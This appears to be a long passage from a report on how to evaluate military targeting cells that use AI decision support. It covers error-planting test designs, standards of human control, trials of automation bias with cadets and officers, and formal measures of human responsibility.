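Planting errors makes tests of this size practical. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time would need to make about 1,200 recommendations to produce 60 errors, which would take 100 hours at the plan's rate of 12 an hour. With four errors planted in every 24 items, the cell would see 60 errors in 30 hours. The drawback is that frequent errors make the cell more suspicious of the software.

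The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials with the same cell are not. An analyst who has never seen a drilling rig may miss every rig. If a commander snaps at the first person to raise a doubt, everyone may stop raising them. Catching one planted error also makes a cell search more carefully for the next. Sixty catches by one cell are useful evidence about its four members, but the army wants to know about all the cells that will use the software.

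Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *k* is the number of errors each cell faces, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a cell are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different cells) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.2 and that all 60 planted errors were caught.

| Cells | Errors for each | Effective number | Approximate upper bound |
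|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 47% |
| 5 | 12 | 19 | 15% |
| 20 | 3 | 43 | 7% |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5% |

These bounds are rough, and *ρ* has to come from earlier tests because it cannot be estimated from a perfect result. On the same assumption, the plan for the example cell, which gives each of four cells eight errors in the AI sessions, could not push the bound below about 20 per cent. The plan is big enough to find serious weaknesses but too small to certify that cells rarely miss errors. Evaluators should also vary the errors, because if every cell sees the same drilling rig, the test measures only how well cells recognise that rig.

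### Four standards of human control

Even a precise miss rate would not show whether people had enough control over a strike. Governments and researchers have proposed several standards for that control, and a multinational staff may have to satisfy more than one. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners.

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) attaches some observable conditions to it. Trained operators must readily understand which actions they perform and which the weapon performs, and they must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

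An article in War on the Rocks argues that human judgement is exercised in the decision to authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. It adds that the phrase "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. By contrast, the Senate's draft law would require systems to give controllers adequate monitoring data and a fail-safe that allows manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The dispute determines whether evaluators should concentrate on what the commander knew before approving a strike or on whether somebody could still stop it afterwards.

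Meaningful human control has no universal definition, but Hepworth and colleagues summarise four elements that definitions tend to share: people with training and clear information, a way for them to intervene and enough time to use it, a predictable and reliable system, and an accountability framework that covers the system's whole life. An exercise can test the first two directly, but reliability is mostly a matter for software tests.

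In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) proposes that meaningful human control requires meaningful human deliberation when AI suggests courses of action. Under this proposal, people must have enough time and understand the system's limits well enough to assess and compare its suggestions critically. Drinkall argues that automation bias and faster decision cycles erode this ability even when a person formally approves each action. That argument rests on earlier research about people. Language models made the decisions in Drinkall's own 90 simulations, so the results do not show how well a commander would deliberate.

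Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with Meaningful Human Command. A commander sets a mission's purpose, limits and the events that require a report, and the machine decides how to carry it out. They argue that constant control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on communications that an enemy can jam. The idea builds on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. They illustrate it with the fictional evacuation and report no trial. They also had robots in mind, so the idea must be adapted somewhat for targeting software.

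| Standard | What an observer could look for in the example cell | How a strike on the drilling rig could still meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Before approving, the commander can state the conditions of the strike and the software's limits | The commander judged sensibly from a misleading summary |
| Meaningful human control | A member with authority has the evidence and can stop the strike within eight minutes | That member could have stopped it but believed the label |
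| Meaningful human deliberation | The commander compares at least two options and names a weakness in the evidence | The commander compared them and chose wrongly |
| Meaningful Human Command | The commander sets limits and reporting triggers in advance, and the software reports when it reaches one | The order set no limit on the age of intelligence |

The observable behaviours, which are illustrative, suggest that all four standards mainly concern how people decide, so a cell could meet any of them and still hit the wrong target, or fail one and still reach the right result. If the commander banned strikes based on old messages and the software enforced the ban, that would satisfy Meaningful Human Command, even though nobody would have deliberated about the drilling rig. Evaluators therefore need to report the standard and the four outcomes separately.

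### Should a slower cell score worse?

Hepworth and colleagues stress the need to decide faster than an adversary, and a launcher that drives away can fire the next day. But critics at the Washington hearing reported by Oliverio warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. Research cited by Richard and colleagues also suggests that more time helps people who supervise remote vehicles and other systems. The time available to intervene was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well they took over, and often mattered more than experience.

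Evaluators should not award points for speed itself. If a target will stay put for eight minutes, a cell loses nothing on that target by deciding in seven rather than two. Slowness matters when the window closes or the next target has to wait, and evaluators can count both by adding a fifth outcome, "expired", for recommendations that nobody decided on in time. When a right recommendation expires, the target is lost. A wrong one that expires does no harm, but it should not count as a catch, because nobody rejected it.

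Suppose a session contains 20 right recommendations and four wrong ones. A fast cell follows 19 of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. A careful cell follows 15 of the right ones, lets five expire and rejects all four wrong ones. The careful cell avoids three wrongful strikes but misses four more valid targets than the fast cell. Many commanders would prefer the fast cell if those targets were launchers about to fire on a town, but the careful cell is clearly better if they were supply dumps that would still be there in the morning. An overall score would hide this trade-off, so the evaluator should report it and apply the weights set before the test.

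### Perfection, or the same cell without AI?

No cell is perfect, so software that halved wrongful strikes would still fail a test that required perfection. Some researchers therefore ask whether the person does better with the AI than alone, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). That comparison is demanding too. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

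Evaluators also cannot estimate a team's performance by testing the people and the software separately. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead. They compared a human alone, an AI alone and several ways of combining them, such as having the human approve the AI's classifications or overrule its routes. Changing only the human's role significantly changed the results, and the combinations' results did not consistently fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone. The simulated humans were sets of rules, so the results show that the division of work can matter a great deal, but they do not predict how real officers would behave.

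Evaluators can also overrate the software if they compare the cell with and without AI on error rates alone. Suppose that without AI the cell handles 12 targets an hour and wrongly strikes 10 per cent of them, or 1.2 an hour. With AI it handles 60 and wrongly strikes 4 per cent, or 2.4 an hour. The error rate falls, but the cell makes twice as many wrongful strikes an hour. Evaluators should report the error rate, the number of wrongful strikes an hour and the number of valid targets struck.

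The comparison also needs a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent, evaluators would need about 200 planted errors with AI and another 200 without it, before allowing for repeated trials with the same cells.

Comparing cells with and without AI is a suitable way to judge ordinary mistakes but not breaches of authority. If a cell without AI sometimes obeys an instruction to skip legal review, that does not make it acceptable for a cell with AI to do so.

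A reasonable pass mark for the example cell would therefore combine the two approaches. It could require an upper bound on the miss rate below a stated limit, no more wrongful strikes an hour than without AI, and no unauthorised strikes during the test. It would also need a limit on lost targets, or a cell could pass by refusing everything. If the limit on the miss rate were 5 per cent and four cells caught every planted error, the evaluator should still report the result as inconclusive, because the test was too small to put the upper bound below that limit.

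## What have trials with military personnel found?

Armed forces have run several trials of people making decisions with AI, but the published results fall far short of the pass mark suggested for the example cell. The trials that deliberately gave people wrong advice tested individuals, while those with whole teams mostly measured how quickly the teams worked and how many usable plans they produced.

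### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment at West Point in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets classified ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. Five of these ten rounds were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden in the picture.

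Advice followed most answers, and the researchers randomly varied whether it was right. They also varied whether its source, an algorithm or a human analyst, had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

The comparison group came from an earlier experiment with the same task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Automation bias varied with participants' background in AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. For the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

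| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they appear to be based on all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, using only trials with wrong advice. A rough calculation supports the regression result. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets made their 20 errors in about 258 trials with wrong advice, a rate of 7.8 per cent. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

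The same arithmetic casts doubt on the finding about correct advice. If half the advice was correct, 229 rejections in about 258 trials would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues probably counted advice as followed only when a person changed their answer to match it. A cadet who agreed with the correct advice from the start would then count as rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer, so it does not show that cadets rejected nearly half of the correct advice.

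Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, may explain why cadets showed less automation bias. The cadets' trust was calibrated in that they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had undergone extensive testing, and whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. The amount of testing had almost no effect on the young civilians.

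However, the regression gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains the gap between cadets and civilians. The gap remained after controlling for each person's background in AI, trust in AI and practice score, none of which predicted who followed wrong advice. It could reflect military training in general, the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became much more common. Kahn and colleagues think the time between the surveys matters little, because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of AI.

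The experiment tested only individuals and examined only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating it with sergeants, other services and mid-career officers. They also suggest team experiments on what happens when official procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Those experiments would involve the chain of command, because the mistake would start with whoever wrote the procedures.

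### Ignoring the software

Australian trainee officers seem to have taken even less notice of AI. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 of them. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an AI system would add, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

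The labels made no significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly, and what the stranger was holding mattered far more. In one set of clips, trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera than a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply about 93 per cent correct decisions with the rifle and 29 per cent with the camera in the sharper footage. The correct decision with the camera was to hold fire, so most trainees who saw it would have shot someone harmless. An accurate label could have prevented these mistakes, but the trainees gave the labels little weight.

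Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, and think this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. Trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, as the analyst in the example cell can see the drilling rig. The commander in that cell has only a summary and cannot check the video as easily.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. It tested a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses to choose targets, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

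This seems to conflict with the reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in 20 seconds, but both could be accurate. Participants in an experiment have no queue of real targets and no superior demanding more strikes, and they know that researchers will study their answers. High stakes may also make people wary of any recommendation, whatever its source. An evaluator who repeated the experiment with the example cell should therefore also have a human analyst recommend some of the same strikes.

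### What senior officers say they trust

Evidence about more senior officers comes mainly from surveys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most aged 36 to 55. Each officer rated their trust in AI in nine imaginary cases. Lushenko randomly varied features such as the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, the rules governing its use, and the number of casualties, to estimate how each affected trust.

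On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian casualties were highest. Officers trusted AI more under international regulation, but an adversary's use of the same technology made no clear difference. Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College weighed largely similar considerations.

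These are individuals' attitudes, and Lushenko notes that the survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Attitudes may also be a poor guide to what officers do. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war. But Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve AI they do not trust. If that also applies to individual recommendations, the commander in the example cell might approve the strike on the drilling rig while privately doubting the label. An exercise could record both the doubt and the approval, which a survey about trust would miss.

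### The Air Force's decision sprints

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested teams in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons, work alongside software developers who write AI tools for them. The Air Force then compares performance with and without the tools.

In the first sprint, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's claims that the tools made the staff's decision-making seven times faster, doubled the number of problems they could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions. The AI made about as many errors as people did. Some of the improvement could have come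 from practice, because the staff had AI only on their second attempt. The plan for the example cell avoids this by varying the order.

The second sprint, in July 2025, compared how teams with and without AI chose a weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. In Claude's example, the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud.

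The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 per cent of one tool's solutions were valid, the rate the account gives in one case, about 1,800 would be invalid. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 solutions. Staff would therefore have to rely on software to select which options they saw, which is how Talbert's triage trap begins.

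The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the most impressive figures for quality. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that operators from the United States, Canada and Britain used AI to plan sequences of actions, such as moving aircraft between bases or attacking a distant target. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

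This compares the best software with typical human performance, so average software might have had a smaller lead. Henley does not say who judged the plans or whether they knew which ones came from AI. The simulation could not fully model the weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The third sprint may therefore have been a weak test of the kind of mistake the software made with the infrared weapon. The 97 per cent figure covers the plans the software offered, but the chain of command is responsible for the plans it chooses.

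Operators trusted the tools more as the sprint went on. Henley quotes an American lieutenant who was sceptical at first but came to see some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that staff could build on. That trust is helpful if staff can still find what is missing. Planting errors in the output would have tested this, but Henley doesn't mention any.

Later rounds have been more ambitious, but the Air Force has published few results. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports early signs of much faster decisions in a follow-on experiment in May 2026, though analysis was still under way in July. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered the newest sprint in September. The sprint's crew had a Space Force leader and faced changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2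 with AI, Space Force integration*).

Changing those rules is a good way to test authority, because a strike a crew could approve at the start might need a superior's permission an hour later. But Henley gives no figures and does not report whether anyone exceeded their authority. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says future experiments will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would be more realistic, though evaluators would find it harder to agree on which plans were valid.

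The sprints tested teams, and in the second one researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on workload and teamwork. Those data might show who questioned the software and who deferred to it, but the official account reports only that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre of the process.

### Wargames at the Army's colleges

The US Army War College has produced a more worrying account of teams using AI. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame held on 18 July 2025 as part of a course for officers who staff the Army's regional headquarters. One team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it.

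The software's plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players realised this 30 minutes into the game, but one of them deferred to the software anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation had anchored the team's thinking, delayed the necessary changes and nearly made it lose the game.

However, the team did find the flaw, and the quotation comes from one player. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how quickly a team without AI would have abandoned an equally bad plan. People are often reluctant to give up a plan they have spent half an hour on, even when a colleague, not an AI, wrote it.

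In an earlier exercise, on 1 July, trainee Army strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They left out Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that AI could not prompt the students to consider something missing from its information. But the lead facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news, so the AI may not have caused the omission, though it failed to correct it. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both events "anecdotal and experiential".

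Officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College seem to have challenged AI more readily. According to Small Wars Journal, 32 officers in the November 2025 wargame corrected an AI agent several times and identified 40 per cent more risks and possible developments than groups without AI. The agent detected a fuel shortage that the officers planning supplies had missed.

The officers checked the agent's results in discussions of 60 to 90 seconds. The results were typically 800 to 1,200 words long, which takes three to five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Unless the officers had read each result beforehand or divided it among themselves, they had time to check only part of it. Instructors and students at the college wrote the article, so it is not an independent evaluation.

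Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes another wargame at the college, in which an AI calculated that a friendly battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power while reducing a larger enemy force to 40 per cent. The staff thought this was too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the AI cited the battalion's full artillery and air support, whose effect the staff had underestimated. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the battalion's remaining strength fell to between 55 and 70 per cent. They then decided the original result was sound.

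Asking for the reasoning was good practice, and it exposed an assumption the staff had not noticed. But the new results came from the same kind of AI, so they showed that it was consistent, but not that it was correct. An AI that always exaggerated the effect of artillery would have passed the same check. The staff also had reason to be suspicious because, earlier in the wargame, the AI had repeatedly favoured their side when they gave it detailed instructions.

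### Why the results disagree

The West Point experiment suggests that training may help people judge when to trust AI, while the War College game suggests that officers defer to it even when they know better. These findings can be reconciled. If officers follow wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, as the cadets did, one will occasionally say that the machine said it was okay. One such remark cannot show that deference is common or that working in a group causes it.

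The trials also differed in how easily people could check the advice:

| Trial | Who received the advice | How they could check it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point | Cadets working alone | Compare the picture with a guide | Rarely followed wrong advice |
| Australia | Trainee officers working alone | Watch the video | Gave the labels little weight |
| War College, 18 July | A planning team | Work out whether the plan had enough resources | Found the flaw after 30 minutes, though one player still deferred |
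| Staff college, second wargame | A planning team | Ask for the AI's reasoning and run the turn again | Doubted the result, then accepted it |

People relied on AI least when they could look at the target themselves. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to prove the advice wrong, so their result may apply to the analyst in the example cell, who has the video open, but not to the commander.

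Seniority could help or hinder officers in judging an AI recommendation. Senior officers have more experience to compare it with, but they may not have interpreted drone footage for years. Lushenko's survey suggests that they are cautious about AI, though it didn't test whether they could spot its mistakes. Differences in rank within a team could matter even more. Unlike a cadet who rejects only an algorithm's advice, an analyst who rejects a label after the commander has accepted it is contradicting the commander. None of the published accounts describes a trial that followed a bad recommendation through people of different ranks and recorded who objected.

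The stakes also differed between trials. Cadets earned course credit for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly, and the War College team risked only losing a game. The Israeli participants considered hypothetical strikes and were most averse to AI when civilian casualties were high. High stakes might therefore make people more careful. But a real cell also has to worry about letting a launcher escape, which could push it towards accepting the software's advice.

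The team setting matters because individual scores do not determine how a group will perform. In the example cell, three members can stop a strike. If each followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, as the cadets did, and judged independently, all three would follow it in about one case in 1,750. If the second and third copied the first, all three would follow it in about one case in 12.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving similar groups of officers the same wrong recommendation in four ways. The first group would see the drilling rig's label with the video, and the second would see only the commander's summary. The third and fourth would also see the label and video, but the third would be told that a junior colleague had accepted the label, and the fourth that their own superior had. If the second group approved far more strikes than the first, the main problem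 would be a lack of evidence, and the Army could fix it by showing commanders the video. If only the fourth group approved more, the problem would be deference to rank, and showing commanders the video would not solve it.

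## How can responsibility be allocated and measured while a decision is being made?

An analyst who accepts a label that a superior has already accepted may be deferring to rank, or may believe that checking the label was the superior's job. Evaluators can tell which only if somebody wrote down beforehand whose job it was, and if they ask the analyst afterwards.

### Who is supposed to do what

A simple way to write this down is a chart that names, for each step, who may decide, whom they must consult, who can veto the decision and who answers for it. Project managers use a similar table called a RACI chart, short for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. This illustrative version covers the example cell:

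| Step | May decide | Must consult | Can veto | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the confidence level at which the software lists a target | Senior officer above the cell | Commander | Nobody in the cell | Senior officer |
| Accept the label and check the age of the intelligence | Analyst | Nobody | Targeting officer or commander | Analyst |
| Choose the weapon and timing | Targeting officer | Analyst | Commander | Targeting officer |
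| Approve the strike | Commander | Legal adviser | Higher command, if expected civilian harm exceeds the commander's limit | Commander |
| Skip items when the list grows too long | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column names the person who owes the duty. Under Australian command doctrine, the commander would also answer for what the other three do.

Filling in the chart can expose problems before anyone runs an exercise. At 60 recommendations an hour, someone in the cell will have to skip some, but nobody has the authority to choose which ones. The legal adviser has a duty to advise but no power to stop a strike, which is reasonable if the adviser answers only for the advice. If the adviser also had to answer for the strike, the job would be a responsibility-authority double bind, Douer and Meyer's (2018) term in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model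 of Human Interaction with Automation* for having a role without the authority to control what happens.

Evaluators then compare the chart with recordings of what people did and with what each member believed. A hypothetical session might produce these results:

| Duty | On the chart | In the recording | Members' answers when asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the age of the message | Analyst | Nobody did it | The analyst named the legal adviser; the others named the analyst |
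| Choose the weapon | Targeting officer | Targeting officer | All four named the targeting officer |
| Refuse a strike that would cause too much harm | Commander | The legal adviser persuaded the targeting officer to drop it | The commander named the commander; the others named the legal adviser |
| Skip items | Nobody | The targeting officer deleted seven | The commander thought the cell had skipped none |

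The analyst did not knowingly neglect the message, so a better briefing might solve the problem. If the analyst had known about the duty and still not done it, evaluators would need to look at workload first. The legal adviser has acquired a veto that nobody granted. The veto may have saved lives, but the commander never saw the proposed strike and so could not weigh what the cell lost by dropping it. The army could forbid the veto or add it to the chart. Authority had shifted in a similar way on the USS Vincennes, where the information coordinator had begun to take over from the officer formally in charge of air defence.

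Evaluators should wait until after the session to ask who checks the age of messages, because asking beforehand will probably prompt somebody to start checking. They should ask before revealing the planted errors, and include the question among others about routine duties. They should also interview members in separate rooms, so that nobody simply repeats the commander's answer.

A chart cannot show whether a person affected the decisions. An analyst who opens every video and accepts every label has done everything on the chart, but the cell would have made the same decisions without them.

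### How much the person changed

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a measure of that difference. They separate role responsibility, meaning a person's duties, from causal responsibility, meaning the person's influence on the outcome, and they measure the second with entropy. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a result, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a result that everybody knows in advance has none. When the person makes the final decision, the formula is

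causal share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

where *X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the software's output. *H*(*X*) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left for an observer who already knows the output. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose that the software recommends striking half of all vehicles and leaving the other half alone, and that an officer departs from 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation. The officer's decisions are still evenly split, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. The uncertainty left is

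*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

and the causal share is therefore 0.29. The same calculation gives scores for other officers:

| Recommendations the officer departs from | Causal share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50%, by flipping a coin | 1 |
| All | 0 |

Changing one in 20 decisions already gives a score of 0.29, so the score is not the percentage of decisions that the officer changed. An officer who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because an observer who knew the recommendations could predict every decision.

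The coin-flipper has the highest possible score and is right half the time. Officers with identical scores can also differ in quality. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time. One officer rejects only its wrong recommendations and is always right. Another rejects 5 per cent of recommendations at random and is right 90.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the software alone. Both score 0.29. Evaluators should therefore report the causal share only alongside the rates at which the officer rejects wrong and right recommendations.

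Evaluators also need to decide which vehicles to include. The example cell sees only the 60 vehicles that the software recommends striking. If evaluators count only those, the software's yes-or-no output never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty. An officer who rejects three of the 60 then scores 1. But suppose the software examined 1,000 vehicles to produce the list, and nobody looked at the other 940. Including all 1,000 lowers the officer's score to about 0.05. The lower figure better reflects the officer's influence over which vehicles the cell struck, because it counts the choices the software made before anyone saw the list. Those choices may matter most in Talbert's triage trap.

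### More influence can mean worse decisions

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a model in which a weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person decides whether to engage. If the automation was more than twice as good as the person at telling the two apart, the person's share fell below 20 per cent. If their abilities were similar, the person's share was 40 to 60 per cent when both were good and 60 to 80 per cent when both were poor. The share was the same whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless somebody stopped it. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading.

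The conclusion is a sound warning, but the model is idealised. It assumes that the person is rational, knows how accurate the automation is and has evidence independent of the automation's. In the example cell, the analyst and the vision model use the same video, so a blurred picture could cause errors in both. The idealised model also leaves out time. A commander too distracted to respond within the eight minutes allowed would block a strike that needed approval but allow one that went ahead by default.

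Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the formula in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Sixty students acted as factory quality inspectors, judging whether each rectangle on a screen represented a good item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed a classification system's output. The two kinds of rectangle were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the rest. Every student completed 100 trials with a good system and 100 with a poor one.

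| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted causal share | Measured causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The prediction was close in most cases but badly wrong for students with poor ability and a good system, who overestimated themselves and gave the system too little weight. Their sensitivity was 2.0 with the system's help, while the system alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better to always follow it. An army that required a minimum causal share as proof of human control would have passed these students because of the same influence that made the results worse.

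To apply the formula to a real cell, evaluators also need many decisions made under stable conditions. They can't score a single strike, because one decision doesn't show how often the officer would have chosen differently. Learning and fatigue change how people use software, so evaluators should calculate separate scores for the beginning and end of a night shift.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. One estimates how much the person's own information contributed to the best available judgement of the situation. For example, if the software's evidence indicates a 93 per cent chance of a rocket launcher and the video is too blurred to be evidence either way, a rational analyst who combined the two would still arrive at 93 per cent. The human contribution is therefore zero, however carefully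 the analyst studied the video.

The other measure scores how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew:

reasonableness = e^(*U*(chosen action) − *U*(best action))

*U* is the expected value of an action, counting its possible benefits and harms. The best action scores 1. If holding fire was worth two units more than striking, striking scores about 0.14. But the score depends on the units someone chooses. Doubling every value would keep the options in the same order but cut the score to about 0.02. The score is therefore more useful for comparing decisions on one agreed scale than for judging a single officer.

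### When several people could have stopped it

Dividing influence between a person and a machine leaves open how to treat four people who all let the same strike through. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to do this, based on how close each person came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*N* + 1)

*N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before the outcome depended on this person. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1.

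| Rule for approving a strike | What happened | Degree for each person who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four people can veto | Nobody did | 1 |
| Two of three votes suffice | All three approved | 1/2 |
| Two of three votes suffice | Two approved, one objected | 1 |

Individual degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to 1. If four people each have a veto, each has a degree of 1, and giving a fifth person a veto does not lower the others' degrees. In a majority vote where everyone agrees, however, adding voters lowers everyone's degree. An army that wanted to avoid diluting individual responsibility would therefore prefer vetoes to votes, though a single mistaken veto could then let a launcher escape.

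In the example cell, the analyst, the targeting officer and the commander could each have stopped the strike on the drilling rig, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The legal adviser failed to ask about the message, which was six hours old. If the commander would have cancelled the strike on learning its age, the adviser's degree for that failure is also 1. If the commander would have gone ahead anyway, it is 0. During an exercise, observers can gather evidence on this by counting how often the commander changes a decision after the adviser objects.

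This measure can give the opposite result to the entropy formula. Under the entropy formula, a commander who approves every recommendation has an average causal share of 0 because the software's output predicts every decision. Under this measure, the same commander has a degree of 1 for each strike that a veto would have stopped. The results differ because the entropy formula reflects how the commander usually decides, while this measure counts the ability to veto a strike even if the commander never uses it.

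Some evidence suggests that the formula matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested it in a group game that involved counting triangles, where it predicted participants' judgments better than two simpler models did. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how a cell's members might judge one another, though shared intuitions about responsibility can still be unfair.

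Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what a person believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of one tenth.

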